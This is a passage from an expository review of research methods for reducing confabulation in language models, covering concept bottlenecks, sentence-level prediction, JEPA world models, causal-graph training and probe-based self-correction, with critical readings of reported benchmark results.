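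Shani sorts existing methods by where their concepts come from and when they are introduced. The concepts may come from the model's own representations or from outside sources, such as a database of facts and relations. They may be introduced through the training objective, the architecture, text generation or a later analysis. A concept bottleneck introduces them through the architecture. Most of the methods Shani lists for detecting hallucinations compare a finished answer with an outside database. They catch errors by looking up facts, which a list of topics does not contain.

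A list of concepts made by people is easier to understand, but it can erase distinctions that a model would otherwise have learned. Concepts that a model forms on its own, however, may not match any that people use. Shani also points out that researchers have no common benchmark for comparing these methods, so the claim that concepts designed by people work better than those a model forms remains largely untested.

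A more basic limitation, Shani concedes, is that making concepts explicit does not make a network combine them according to rules. People can understand a new combination of familiar concepts because they know how the parts fit together. A bottleneck gives a network the parts, but the network may still combine them through learned associations. Shani knows of no current language model whose representation truly builds larger concepts out of smaller ones.

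Steerling-8B combines concepts simply by adding their contributions, and order makes no difference to a sum. "The landlord owes the tenant the deposit" and "The tenant owes the landlord the deposit" involve the same parties, the same deposit and the same area of law, but they differ in who owes whom, which is the fact that matters in a dispute over the deposit. If the named concepts are equally active in both sentences, that difference must lie in the unlabelled concepts or the residual.

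## Predicting abstract representations in place of words or pixels

Steerling-8B contains named concepts, but it still learns by predicting tokens, so its training depends on exact wording. If the next word is "mother" and a model gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is the same whether the other 80% goes to "mom" or to "plumber". Some researchers want models to predict the meaning of what comes next, regardless of phrasing. The same idea applies to video, where a model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf on a tree, even though most of the leaves are irrelevant to driving.

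### One sentence at a time

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Large Concept Model, which predicts whole sentences. The model relies on an existing system, SONAR, whose encoder turns a sentence into an embedding (a fixed-length list of numbers) and whose decoder turns an embedding back into a sentence. Both learned largely from translation between English and 200 languages, so a sentence and its translation should have similar embeddings.

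To continue a text, the system encodes each sentence so far. A predictor then outputs an embedding for the next sentence, and the decoder turns it into a sentence in any of the 200 languages. Barrault and colleagues trained only the predictor. The largest version had 7 billion weights and was trained on about 2.7 trillion tokens of text.

The simplest version minimises the squared distance between the predicted embedding x̂ₙ and the real one xₙ:

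loss = ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖², where x̂ₙ = f(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training a model to predict the next sentence's embedding by minimising squared error works badly when a text could continue in several ways. Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to report that the court ruled for the tenant or for the landlord. Suppose also that the two embeddings differ in one number, 1 for the tenant and −1 for the landlord. Predicting either ruling gives an average squared error of 2, because the prediction is off by 2 half of the time. Predicting 0 gives an error of 1. Training therefore favours a point between the two embeddings, which may not decode to a sensible sentence.

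Barrault and colleagues' main solution was diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The predictor starts with random numbers and removes the noise from them in about 40 steps, guided by the earlier sentences. Different starting numbers lead to different sentences, so the predictor can produce one ruling or the other. Among the versions with 1.6 billion weights, the two diffusion models did much better than the rest, but a token-predicting model of the same size did even better.

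### Shorter summaries with better support

Summarisation was the closest test of confabulation. *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper* reproduces results for long documents, where each summary should be a tenth as long as its source. The table compares the 7-billion-weight model with a conventional model of similar size. Other models assigned the last three scores, which run from 0 to 1.

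| Measure | Large Concept Model | Conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Length compared with the source | 8.9% | 12.8% |
| Similarity to a reference summary (ROUGE-L) | 29.4 | 42.9 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Support from the source | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Coverage of the main ideas | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The Large Concept Model's summaries were better supported by their sources. They were also about 30% shorter and covered fewer of the main ideas, so they probably made fewer claims that could be wrong. A fair comparison would hold the number of claims equal. Graphcore Research, in a review also titled *Large Concept Models*, notes that automatic scores for source support are highly sensitive to data leakage, meaning overlap between the test material and what a model has already seen. Because the source text contains all the facts a summary needs, the test measures how often a model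 distorts what it reads, but not how often it invents a fact it never learned.

Sentence embeddings can be weak on factual details. Two sentences that differ only in a date may have similar embeddings, so squared distance would barely penalise the wrong date. Barrault and colleagues call a sentence fragile if it is hard to decode correctly after a little noise is added to its embedding, and one version of their training gave such sentences less weight. This makes sense for learning the general flow of a text, but if sentences with exact names and numbers tend to be fragile, it would also weaken the training on those details.

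Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025) went back to scoring words in *SONAR-LLM*. Their model also predicts a sentence embedding, but during training they pass it through the SONAR decoder and compute the loss from the probability the decoder gives to each token of the real next sentence. A wrong date therefore raises the loss directly. They report competitive text quality for models with 39 million to 1.3 billion weights.

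### Giving credit for synonyms

A less drastic change keeps the tokens but accepts several of them as correct. Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, gave Llama-3-8B further training on about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and news abstracts. For each noun, they collected synonyms or broader terms from a dictionary or from Llama itself. One method simply added copies of the sentence with the noun replaced. The other changed the loss to

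−(1/|T\*|) × Σ log p(t)

where T\* is the set of accepted words and the sum runs over every word t in it. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) proposes a different formula, which pools the probabilities first:

−log Σ p(t)

The order of these operations matters. Suppose "mother" and "mom" are both acceptable. One model gives them probabilities of 98% and 1%, and another gives them 50% and 49%. The pooled loss is 0.01 for both, since each gives the concept a total of 99%. The averaged loss is 2.31 for the first and 0.70 for the second, so it rewards a model for using the two words equally often, even where one would sound odd.

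In Yeom and colleagues' example of St Basil's Cathedral, the model split the right answer's probability among several first tokens and chose a wrong one. Neither formula solves this problem, because pooling doesn't penalise the split and averaging encourages it. If three correct first tokens share 50% equally, each has about 17%, and the model still chooses a wrong token with 31%. The model would also have to add up the alternatives' probabilities when it answers, as Yeom and colleagues propose.

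The choice of which words to accept is a more serious concern for confabulation. Iyer and colleagues' example of synonyms for "cake" includes "pie" and "cookie". This training rewards the model for either "cake" or "pie", but a report that somebody baked a pie is false if they baked a cake. For the text "This word has appeared in 53", the ordinary model's top five predictions were all forms of "articles", while the concept-trained models also favoured "searches", "episodes" and "cases". Iyer and colleagues interpret this as broader conceptual understanding, but appearing in 53 articles is different from appearing in 53 episodes, and a model that treats the two as interchangeable misses a difference that determines whether the sentence is true.

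The measured gains are also less consistent than the paper suggests. Perplexity measures prediction error and is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. The baseline, trained on all three sources, had a perplexity of 63.3 on new text from them. Adding sentences with broader terms suggested by Llama lowered this to 55.5, but building the same kind of terms into the loss raised it to 243.7. When Iyer and colleagues trained and tested the models on a single source, the baseline beat every version that used broader terms, whichever of the three sources they used.

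Even the improvement to 55.5 may have little to do with concepts. The baseline was trained on each sentence several times with the same noun, which could make it overconfident, while the other model was trained on varied nouns. A control that inserted random nouns would show whether the nouns' meaning mattered.

Iyer and colleagues then trained the models on seven classification tasks and report that the concept models consistently beat the baselines. On fake news detection, the best concept model scored 71.8% and the best baseline 71.3%. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, one baseline scored 87.2%, higher than nearly all the concept models. There were 32 concept models and only nine baselines, so the concept models had more chances of a lucky score. Luck seems to have mattered, since one version scored 82% on SNLI after training on scientific abstracts and 35%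 after training on news. Iyer and colleagues didn't test for hallucinations, and they acknowledge that their method might lead to them.

### Coarser units and concepts

Several other methods use "concept" to mean something a network learns by itself. *Conceptizer* (2026) summarises one of them, CoCoMix by Tack and colleagues, which uses the features of a sparse autoencoder as concepts. The language model learns to predict these features and mixes them into its internal representation. CoCoMix therefore shares the weakness of sparse autoencoders, whose lists of features are not unique.

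*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) introduces ConceptLM, which gives each chunk of four tokens a code from a learned vocabulary. The model predicts the next code, then uses it to help predict the tokens. The paper reports significant improvements over ordinary models in tests of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion weights trained with this objective from the start, on several trillion tokens.

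Better prediction from coarser units doesn't show that the units are concepts. Four consecutive tokens might be the sentence fragment "returned their deposit on". A whole sentence is closer to a unit of meaning, but most sentences state something about particular people and things, whereas a concept such as "deposit" applies in many sentences. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a concept corresponds to a sentence because this makes the idea testable.

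Predicting larger units saves computation. A standard transformer compares every position in a text with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the length. If sentences are 10 to 20 tokens long, a 2,000-token text has 100 to 200 of them, and comparing sentences instead of tokens reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 100 to 400. Splitting the text into arbitrary pieces of the same size would save just as much. The embeddings' independence from any one language is better evidence of abstraction, because arbitrary pieces of text wouldn't have it. But SONAR learned that independence from translation, before the Large Concept Model made any predictions.

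### Prediction without pixels

In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), LeCun wanted a system that could fill in missing information about the present and predict the results of imagined actions. A JEPA for video has an encoder that turns each frame into an embedding, and a predictor that estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action taken. The model can leave out details that don't help with prediction because it never has to generate the next frame itself.

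Unlike the Large Concept Model, a JEPA usually learns its encoder and predictor together, which creates a problem called collapse. If the encoder turns every frame into the same list of numbers, the predictor can reach zero training error by always outputting that list, even though the list contains no information about the frame. Models that predict words or pixels don't have this problem because their targets are fixed.

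Earlier systems avoided collapse by borrowing an encoder trained for another purpose, by updating a second copy of the encoder slowly, or by adding several penalties to the loss. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use one penalty. LeCun is among the co-authors. Their loss is

‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

where ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted embedding of the next frame, zₜ₊₁ is the real one, and Z is a batch of embeddings. SIGReg picks 1,024 random directions and finds the position of every embedding along each of them. It then measures how far these positions are from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the positions match that curve in every possible direction, the embeddings as a whole must follow the corresponding bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions.

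A constant encoder maps every frame to the same point, so it incurs a large penalty. Shrinking all the embeddings to a tenth of their size would cut the squared error to a hundredth without improving the predictions, but it would also incur a penalty because the embeddings would no longer have a variance of 1.

### Planning and impossible events

LeWorldModel is tiny by current standards, with 15 million weights, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It represents each frame as an embedding of 192 numbers. To plan, it gets a picture of the current scene and one of the goal. It predicts where each of 300 random sequences of actions would lead, keeps the 30 that end closest to the goal's embedding, and generates new sequences similar to those. It repeats this for up to 30 rounds, then carries out the best plan.

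LeWorldModel succeeded 96% of the time in Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder pretrained on about 124 million images, reached 92%, and PLDM, which learns its own encoder using several penalties, reached 78%. LeWorldModel also planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. When Maes and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct pixels, its success rate fell to 86%, which supports the idea that predicting surface detail can hurt performance.

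It did worse than both rivals on the simplest task, in which a dot has to go through a door into another room. Maes and colleagues suggest that such a simple world can't fill 192 dimensions as the penalty requires. But a probe could still read the dot's position from the representation almost perfectly, so the fault may lie in the predictor or the planning.

The encoder leaves out some physically important information. In a task where a robotic arm moves a cube, a linear probe's estimates of the cube's position correlated with the true values at more than 0.99, but its estimates of the cube's rotation about the vertical axis correlated at only 0.06. The other two systems also had trouble with rotation.

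Maes and colleagues borrowed another test from developmental psychology, in which researchers infer what infants expect from how long the infants look at an impossible event. They measured the model's surprise as the gap between the embedding it predicted and the actual one. In three simulated worlds, surprise rose by a statistically significant amount when objects jumped to random positions. It rose less when an object changed colour, and that increase was not significant.

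One would hope for this from a representation of physics, but a jump is an easy violation to detect. A model that had learned only that things move a little between frames would also detect it. Maes and colleagues didn't test subtler violations, such as a block passing through another solid object or moving before anything touches it.

### Varied representations that omit what actions do

In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing collapse isn't enough. Training rewards a JEPA for keeping whatever is easy to predict, such as a static background. The effect of a push is harder to predict because it depends on where the block is and how the agent moves. An encoder could therefore keep plenty of visual information but lose some of what distinguishes one action's result from another's. SIGReg wouldn't detect this, because it checks only how the embeddings are spread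 out, not how they change with the action.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, they train the encoder with an additional small network that predicts the agent's actions from the change in the embeddings, so the encoder must preserve the effects of actions. In the second, they add slight noise to the current image and train the model to predict the same future as it would from the clean image. They freeze the small network but keep its loss, which stops the encoder from making the clean and noisy embeddings match by discarding information about actions.

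The table shows how often each system reached its goal.

| Task and images | LeWorldModel | AVL-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, clean | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Push-T, random noise | 15.3% | 81.5% |
| Push-T, stronger colours | 14.0% | 62.0% |
| Two rooms, clean | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| Two rooms, random noise | 65.7% | 88.7% |
| Two rooms, stronger colours | 54.8% | 86.7% |

LeWorldModel's drop from 96.0% to 14.0% is striking because the method is meant to ignore surface detail, and stronger colours don't move the block or change how it responds to a push. Predicting embeddings allowed the system to ignore the colours, but its training didn't require it to.

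AVL-JEPA's gains under noise are partly unsurprising, since it trained on noisy images. Its improvement on images with altered colours is better evidence, because it never trained on those. Qiao and colleagues also compared the predicted and real effects of 12 sequences of actions from each of 100 starting points in the two rooms. The rank correlation between the predicted and real differences between outcomes rose from 0.35 to 0.53, so the model's predictions had improved but were still far from accurate. All of these tests were in simulation.

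### Falsehoods in an abstract space

A JEPA like LeWorldModel doesn't produce statements, so its results provide no direct evidence about confabulation. In models that generate video, the equivalent errors are visible. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes objects that appear or vanish without cause, and identical actions that have different results at different times. A JEPA produces no images, so it can't make these visible errors, but its predicted embedding can still represent the wrong future, which would be harder for people to notice. Of the 163 world models and related systems that Wang and colleagues examined, only six let a user look up the state or physical properties of objects while the system was running.

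For text, the summarisation scores are the only measurement here relevant to confabulation. Predicting meanings instead of words gives no reason to expect fewer false statements about arbitrary facts. "Kalai was born on 3 July" and "Kalai was born on 15 June" have different meanings, so a model that predicts meanings still has to choose between them. If it has never learned the date, a diffusion version would choose one of many plausible sentences according to its random starting numbers. The squared-distance version would predict a point between them, and the decoder might still turn that point into a fluent sentence containing a date.

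Predicting whole sentences could make such guesses harder to detect. A token model assigns a probability to each possible date, and a low probability is a warning. The squared-distance version gives no probabilities, and a diffusion model doesn't give them as directly. A developer could generate several sentences and check whether their embeddings are close together, much as semantic entropy compares the meanings of repeated answers. But sentences with different dates might also have similar embeddings, so the check would need to compare the decoded dates too.

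## Training language models to draw causal graphs before answering

Large Concept Models and JEPAs change what a network predicts. Another approach, which takes less compute, keeps next-token prediction and adds causal graphs to the training text. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this on four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They conclude that better causal reasoning reduces hallucinations, which is a more direct claim about confabulation than anyone has made for concept bottlenecks or sentence embeddings.

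### The husband, the wife and the alarm

The training questions came from CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of 10,000 yes-or-no questions about causes. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), a program computed each answer from a causal graph, and the benchmark's builders then translated the problem into English. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels.

In one, a husband's choice to set an alarm directly affects both his wife's choice and the alarm, and her choice also affects the alarm. The question gives the probability that it rings:

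| | Wife doesn't set it | Wife sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband doesn't set it | 8% | 54% |
| Husband sets it | 41% | 86% |

The wife sets the alarm 74% of the time when her husband doesn't, and 24% of the time when he does. Disregarding the effect through his wife, does the husband have a positive effect on the alarm?

This is a counterfactual question. We have to imagine that he sets the alarm while she behaves as she would have if he hadn't. With X for the husband, V for the wife and Y for the alarm, the effect is

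Σ_v P(V = v | X = 0) × [P(Y = 1 | X = 1, V = v) − P(Y = 1 | X = 0, V = v)]

If the wife doesn't set the alarm, the husband raises the chance of ringing by 0.41 − 0.08 = 0.33. If she does, he raises it by 0.86 − 0.54 = 0.32. When he doesn't set it, these cases have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.74, so the effect is

0.26 × 0.33 + 0.74 × 0.32 = 0.32

This is positive, so the answer is yes. His overall effect is only about 0.10, because his wife is much less likely to set the alarm when he does.

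### How 6,357 questions became 25,368 examples

Li and colleagues gave each CLadder question and its formal solution to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote out a causal graph listing each variable with its inputs and outputs, then a paragraph of reasoning and a final answer. If the answer differed from CLadder's, the model tried again, up to 15 times. This produced 6,357 examples. They then shuffled the order of each graph's nodes and edges four times, keeping the same reasoning and answer, which brought the total to 25,368. Shuffling may teach a model that the order of the list doesn't matter, but it adds no new causal problems.

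Checking only the final yes or no can miss bad reasoning. CLadder's solution to the alarm question, as Li and colleagues print it, has the wrong numbers in its last line. They add up to 0.44, but the line gives the total as 0.32. The answer is yes with either total. DeepSeek-R1 corrected the calculation.

The four models then learned to reproduce these texts, along with 10,000 general examples meant to preserve their other abilities. The training uses the ordinary loss for predicting tokens, so although it corrects a model whenever it reverses an arrow, as Li and colleagues emphasise, a reversed arrow counts like any other wrong token. CLadder's questions also include the arrows ("Husband has a direct effect on wife and alarm clock"). A model can therefore learn to copy a graph and calculate with it without learning to work out what causes what.

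### Large gains on one test and small gains on two

Li and colleagues compared their training with five ways of prompting the original models to reason in steps, trees or graphs. They also trained versions on the CLadder questions and answers alone. The table shows the percentage of right answers. For prompting, it includes only the best method on each test.

| Model and test | Best prompting | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs |
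|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CLadder | 72.88 | 87.25 | 95.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, WIQA | 52.36 | 49.06 | 55.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval | 51.73 | 44.97 | 54.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, HaluEval | 48.33 | 43.67 | 48.53 |
| Baichuan2-7B, HaluEval | 47.00 | 42.10 | 50.40 |
| Mistral-7B, HaluEval | 46.87 | 49.10 | 51.73 |

WIQA is a set of questions about how a change would affect a process, such as the life cycle of a frog. Li and colleagues used 212 of these questions, so Llama's gain on WIQA was seven more correct answers. The DeepSeek model's gain on HaluEval, the hallucination test, was three more correct judgements out of 1,500.

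The paper's showcase answer on WIQA also raises doubts about what the graphs contribute. Asked whether fewer frogs would result if adults stopped laying eggs, the trained model correctly answered "less". But its graph contradicts itself, listing egg-laying as an input to tadpole survival without listing survival as an output of egg-laying. Its reasoning also departs from the graph by making the frog population depend directly on survival.

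### Passing CLadder without a graph

Li and colleagues point out that 95.33% exceeds the human score of 94.8%. They also tested the model on graphs and stories that weren't in the training data, but this doesn't remove patterns that come from CLadder's templates. In the alarm question, the husband makes ringing more likely whether or not his wife sets the alarm, so a model can answer yes without using the graph or the wife's habits, just by comparing 41 with 8 and 86 with 54.

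In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found many such shortcuts. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" is almost always enough to answer one common type of question. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, answered 87% of questions correctly from surface features of the text. The researchers also trained four language models on questions and answers without graphs. After training on 16,000 examples, all four scored above 94%, including a model with only 3 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B, which had started at 55.7%.

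So a model can reach a score like Li and colleagues' without graphs. Graphs may still help a model learn from fewer distinct questions, since the Mistral model scored 92.76% when trained with them and 67.58% when trained on answers alone.

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the description of the graph from each question, and the scores of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The probabilities often reveal the graph, so this is weaker evidence of shortcuts than it seems. The alarm question, for example, gives the wife's habits separately for each choice her husband makes. Removing the probabilities is a better test, and the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, although some of those questions can be answered with common sense.

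On CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract variable names, the frontier models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. The random forest scored 79.1%. Chance-level scores are odd for models capable of research mathematics, so CounterBench's questions may deserve the same scrutiny as CLadder's.

### Recognising false text

HaluEval contains summaries, conversational replies and answers to questions, each in an accurate version and a version with invented material. A model reads a text and judges whether it contains a hallucination, which *HaluEval* (2023) describes as a test of recognising hallucinations. *aiXamine* (2025) defines the score as the percentage of texts that the model classifies correctly.

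Li and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each of the three tasks. Nearly all their scores are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 judgements per task, or one text from each pair. If each text is equally likely to be the accurate or the false one, random guessing would be right about half the time, as would always giving the same verdict.

With 1,500 judgements, luck can easily move a score by 2.5 points in either direction. Of the four models trained on graphs, only Llama is clearly above chance. Even Llama was right on 44.8% of the question-answering texts, whereas ChatGPT scored 62.59% on that task in 2023, according to *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025).

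Some of the other scores are too far below 50% to be bad luck. One prompting method, which has Llama reason several times and takes the most common answer, scored 43.40%. If all of its verdicts were valid, reversing them would give 56.60%, which is better than the model trained on graphs. But if unclear verdicts counted as errors, a model could improve just by learning to end with a plain yes or no, as every CLadder example does. Li and colleagues' conclusion that their method reduces hallucination "by up to 11%" depends on this weak result. The gains over the best prompting method for each model are between 0.2 and 4.9 points.

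Li and colleagues cite the versions trained only on answers as evidence that the gains come from causal structure and not from extra data. But the training examples for those versions left out the written reasoning as well as the graph, so the models learned to answer immediately. A fairer comparison would use training examples with equally long reasoning but no graph.

The results indicate that training on worked causal problems slightly improved small models' judgements of text they were given. HaluEval doesn't count falsehoods in a model's own answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training reduced them.

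Ngo and Rahgozar (2026), in *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening*, tested an agent that searched 234 abstracts on exercise and dementia and drew causal graphs from what it found. They report no hallucinations in its answers, compared with 10% for a model without access to the abstracts. There were only ten test questions, so 10% is one answer. The questions included how many weeks one exercise programme lasted, which a model can look up but could hardly deduce from a causal graph.

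### Learning a causal rule from examples

CLadder mixes causal rules with arithmetic and everyday stories. Vashishtha, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training*, isolated single rules. One was transitivity, the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. They trained a network with 67 million weights from scratch on about 175,000 examples such as "X1 causes X2. X2 causes X3. Does X1 cause X3? Yes." The variables had random names, so the network couldn't use knowledge of the world.

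The training examples were chains of three to six variables. On a harder test with nine variables, shuffled sentences and some reversed arrows, the best version was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4. A version trained only on chains whose arrows all pointed forward reached 61%, so varied training data helped, as random moves did in Othello. On branched graphs of 12 variables, unlike any in training, the best score was 71%. The network had therefore learned something that carried over to new graphs, but it had not fully mastered the rule, since its accuracy fell as the graphs grew.

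Vashishtha and colleagues also further trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on transitivity. They tested it on Corr2Cause, in which a model reads a description of correlations among variables and judges whether a causal relation follows. The model found 57% of the true relations, up from 23%, and overtook GPT-4 on the main combined score. But only 28% of the relations it affirmed were true, up from 14%. These figures imply that it affirmed roughly as many false relations as before.

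The rule also has exceptions, which Vashishtha and colleagues exclude by assumption. In the alarm question, the husband affects the alarm both directly and through his wife. If she set it only about 2% of the time when he did, the two effects would cancel out, and the alarm would ring on about 42% of days whether or not he set it.

### Causal parrots

A language model can also answer causal questions by repeating what people have written about causes. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) give the example that a scientist could infer from measurements that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can learn it from Wikipedia. Pearl said he had overlooked this kind of causal information in text. Zečević and colleagues call a structural causal model "meta" if observing its variables, which might include a published causal graph, answers questions about interventions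 in another such model.

They conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. On this view, the model is a "causal parrot" that would also repeat false causal claims, which would explain why models are right on some questions and wrong on others. The conjecture also covers further training, so Li and colleagues' graphs would just give the model more to repeat.

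Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that testing the whole conjecture is close to impossible, because nobody can trace every answer to its source. They instead measured how often models were right. On 20 questions about chains of causes, GPT-3 scored 45%, but it scored 100% after seeing a few worked examples. GPT-4 scored 100% without examples, possibly because an earlier version of the paper was in its training data.

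Axiomatic training is evidence against the strictest form of the conjecture. When the small network answers correctly about a new graph with random names, it must be applying some procedure, even if an unreliable one, because it can't be repeating that particular fact. The objection remains strong for familiar subjects, where a right answer may come from memory or from reasoning. Researchers need causal systems that no text describes to tell which.

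### Working out mechanisms from experiments

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) generates such systems from variables that are either on or off. A model is given the results of several experiments and must write a rule for every variable that has causes. For example, if Y is on exactly when R is off, the rule is "Y = not R". A program then runs the rules on those experiments and on new ones, and the answer counts as fully correct only if the rules reproduce all the results. Some versions of the task give the model the causal order of the variables, others hide it, and others also hide which variables have no causes in the system.

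| Fully correct | Order given | Order hidden | Starting variables also hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4% | 29.2% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0% | 12.0% | 3% |
| Symbolic search program | 59.6% | 53.6% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 usually found most of the causal links. With the order hidden, it scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and false links, but it got the complete set right only 28% of the time.

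The search program also failed often, because several sets of rules can fit the same experiments. Batzoglou therefore added experiments until no known alternative fitted. In that version, whenever a language model's rules fitted the given experiments, they also predicted the new ones, so the models failed only when they did not find rules that fitted.

Newer models have since replaced all three that Batzoglou tested, none of which was allowed to use tools. A model that could write and run a search program would probably do much better. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) similarly recommends using established algorithms to infer the graph and language models to help people choose methods and interpret results.

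*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places agents in an imaginary laboratory where properties such as radiation and temperature determine a crystal's frequency through a hidden causal model. An agent sees some past measurements, then chooses its own experiments, adjusting one crystal and observing what changes. It then predicts the frequency of a second crystal and states the causal graph and the equation for frequency it has inferred.

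With six variables and only past measurements, GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but scored 0.47 out of 1 on the causal links. When it could also experiment, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its score on the links rose to 0.80. An agent can predict well by fitting an equation for frequency while getting wrong how the other properties affect one another, in which case the explanation it gives for a correct prediction is a confabulation.

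Agents also settled on explanations too early, leaving about half of their experiments unused whether they succeeded or failed. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, an informal account of the project, reports that final hypotheses matched the agents' own data 90.8% of the time in successful runs and 45.6% of the time in failed runs. Agents that failed therefore often had evidence against the explanations they submitted. Having GPT-5-mini check its hypothesis against its data before answering raised its accuracy with four variables from 48% to 60% without further training.

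## Rewarding a model with its own internal signals of doubt

The agents that failed in CausaLab often had data that contradicted the explanations they submitted. Similarly, language models can internally represent a name as unfamiliar and still invent facts about it. Several groups have tried to make models act on such signals, which is a different aim from teaching them new concepts or causes.

### A signal for unfamiliar names

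Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Then they searched the model's internal representation for features, which are directions that might stand for concepts. They scored each feature by the share of unknown items on which it was active, minus the share of known items on which it was active. To avoid picking a feature that only detected, say, obscure films, they chose the one whose lowest score across the four types of item was highest.

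The chosen feature was active on a made-up player called Wilson Brown, on the film "20 Angry Men" and on the song "Turquoise Submarine". A second feature, chosen in the same way for known items, was active on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

To test whether these features affect answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction, d, to the model's representation, x, at the end of the name and just after the question:

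x ← x + αd

They tried this on 100 questions about unknown items, some of which the smaller Gemma model already declined to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. When the researchers edited the weights so that no part of the network could write to the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also about twice the size of the representation, so they may exaggerate what the feature does in normal use.

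The features came from the base model, which was trained only to predict text, but they controlled refusals in the chat-tuned version. Training on text prediction had therefore produced a signal of missing knowledge, which later training seems to have connected to refusal.

The signal reflects whether the model recognises a name, though, and a model can recognise a name without having learned the fact it is asked for. A model that has learned something about Kalai's research might well recognise his name and still have to guess his birthday.

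### Features that disappear on retraining

Ferrando and colleagues found their features with sparse autoencoders, the tools that rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Training one minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where x̂ is the rebuilt representation and λ sets the price of each active feature. Nobody supplies labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

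The resulting list depends partly on chance, as Shani objected. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, retrained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The runs shared only 30% of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2, a much smaller model. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. These unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Deleting them barely affected the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as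 stable ones.

As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the representation in every run, so they weren't just noise. An autoencoder can find the right region and divide it up differently each time, as with the real and invented variables in the greenhouse.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar "known" and "unknown" features in separate autoencoders for three models, so these features are unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But a developer would need to check that a particular feature recurs before training a model on it. A probe doesn't need this check because its labels determine what it should detect.

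### Four probes

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, used probes in this way in February 2026. Its paper *Features as Rewards* describes how the company trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a conversational model with 12 billion weights, to correct its own false claims.

Gemma wrote long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, picked out nearly 5 million claims and checked each one twice by searching the web. It found support for 65% of them and judged 23% unsupported. The rest were unclear. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The researchers used Gemini's judgments and grades as labels to train four probes on Gemma's activations, two for finding false claims and two for grading repairs.

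When Gemma writes an answer, the system works as follows:

1. The first probe marks the tokens that make up each claim.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false, and flags it if this is above 70%.
3. Gemma receives the flagged claim in a separate prompt and decides whether to keep, correct or retract it.
4. The system inserts any correction or retraction straight after the claim, and Gemma continues the answer from there.

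In one example the researchers picked out, Gemma called Babe Ruth a "12-time World Series champion". The inserted text begins "actually, let me check that" and gives the right number, seven. The false claim stays in the answer alongside the correction.

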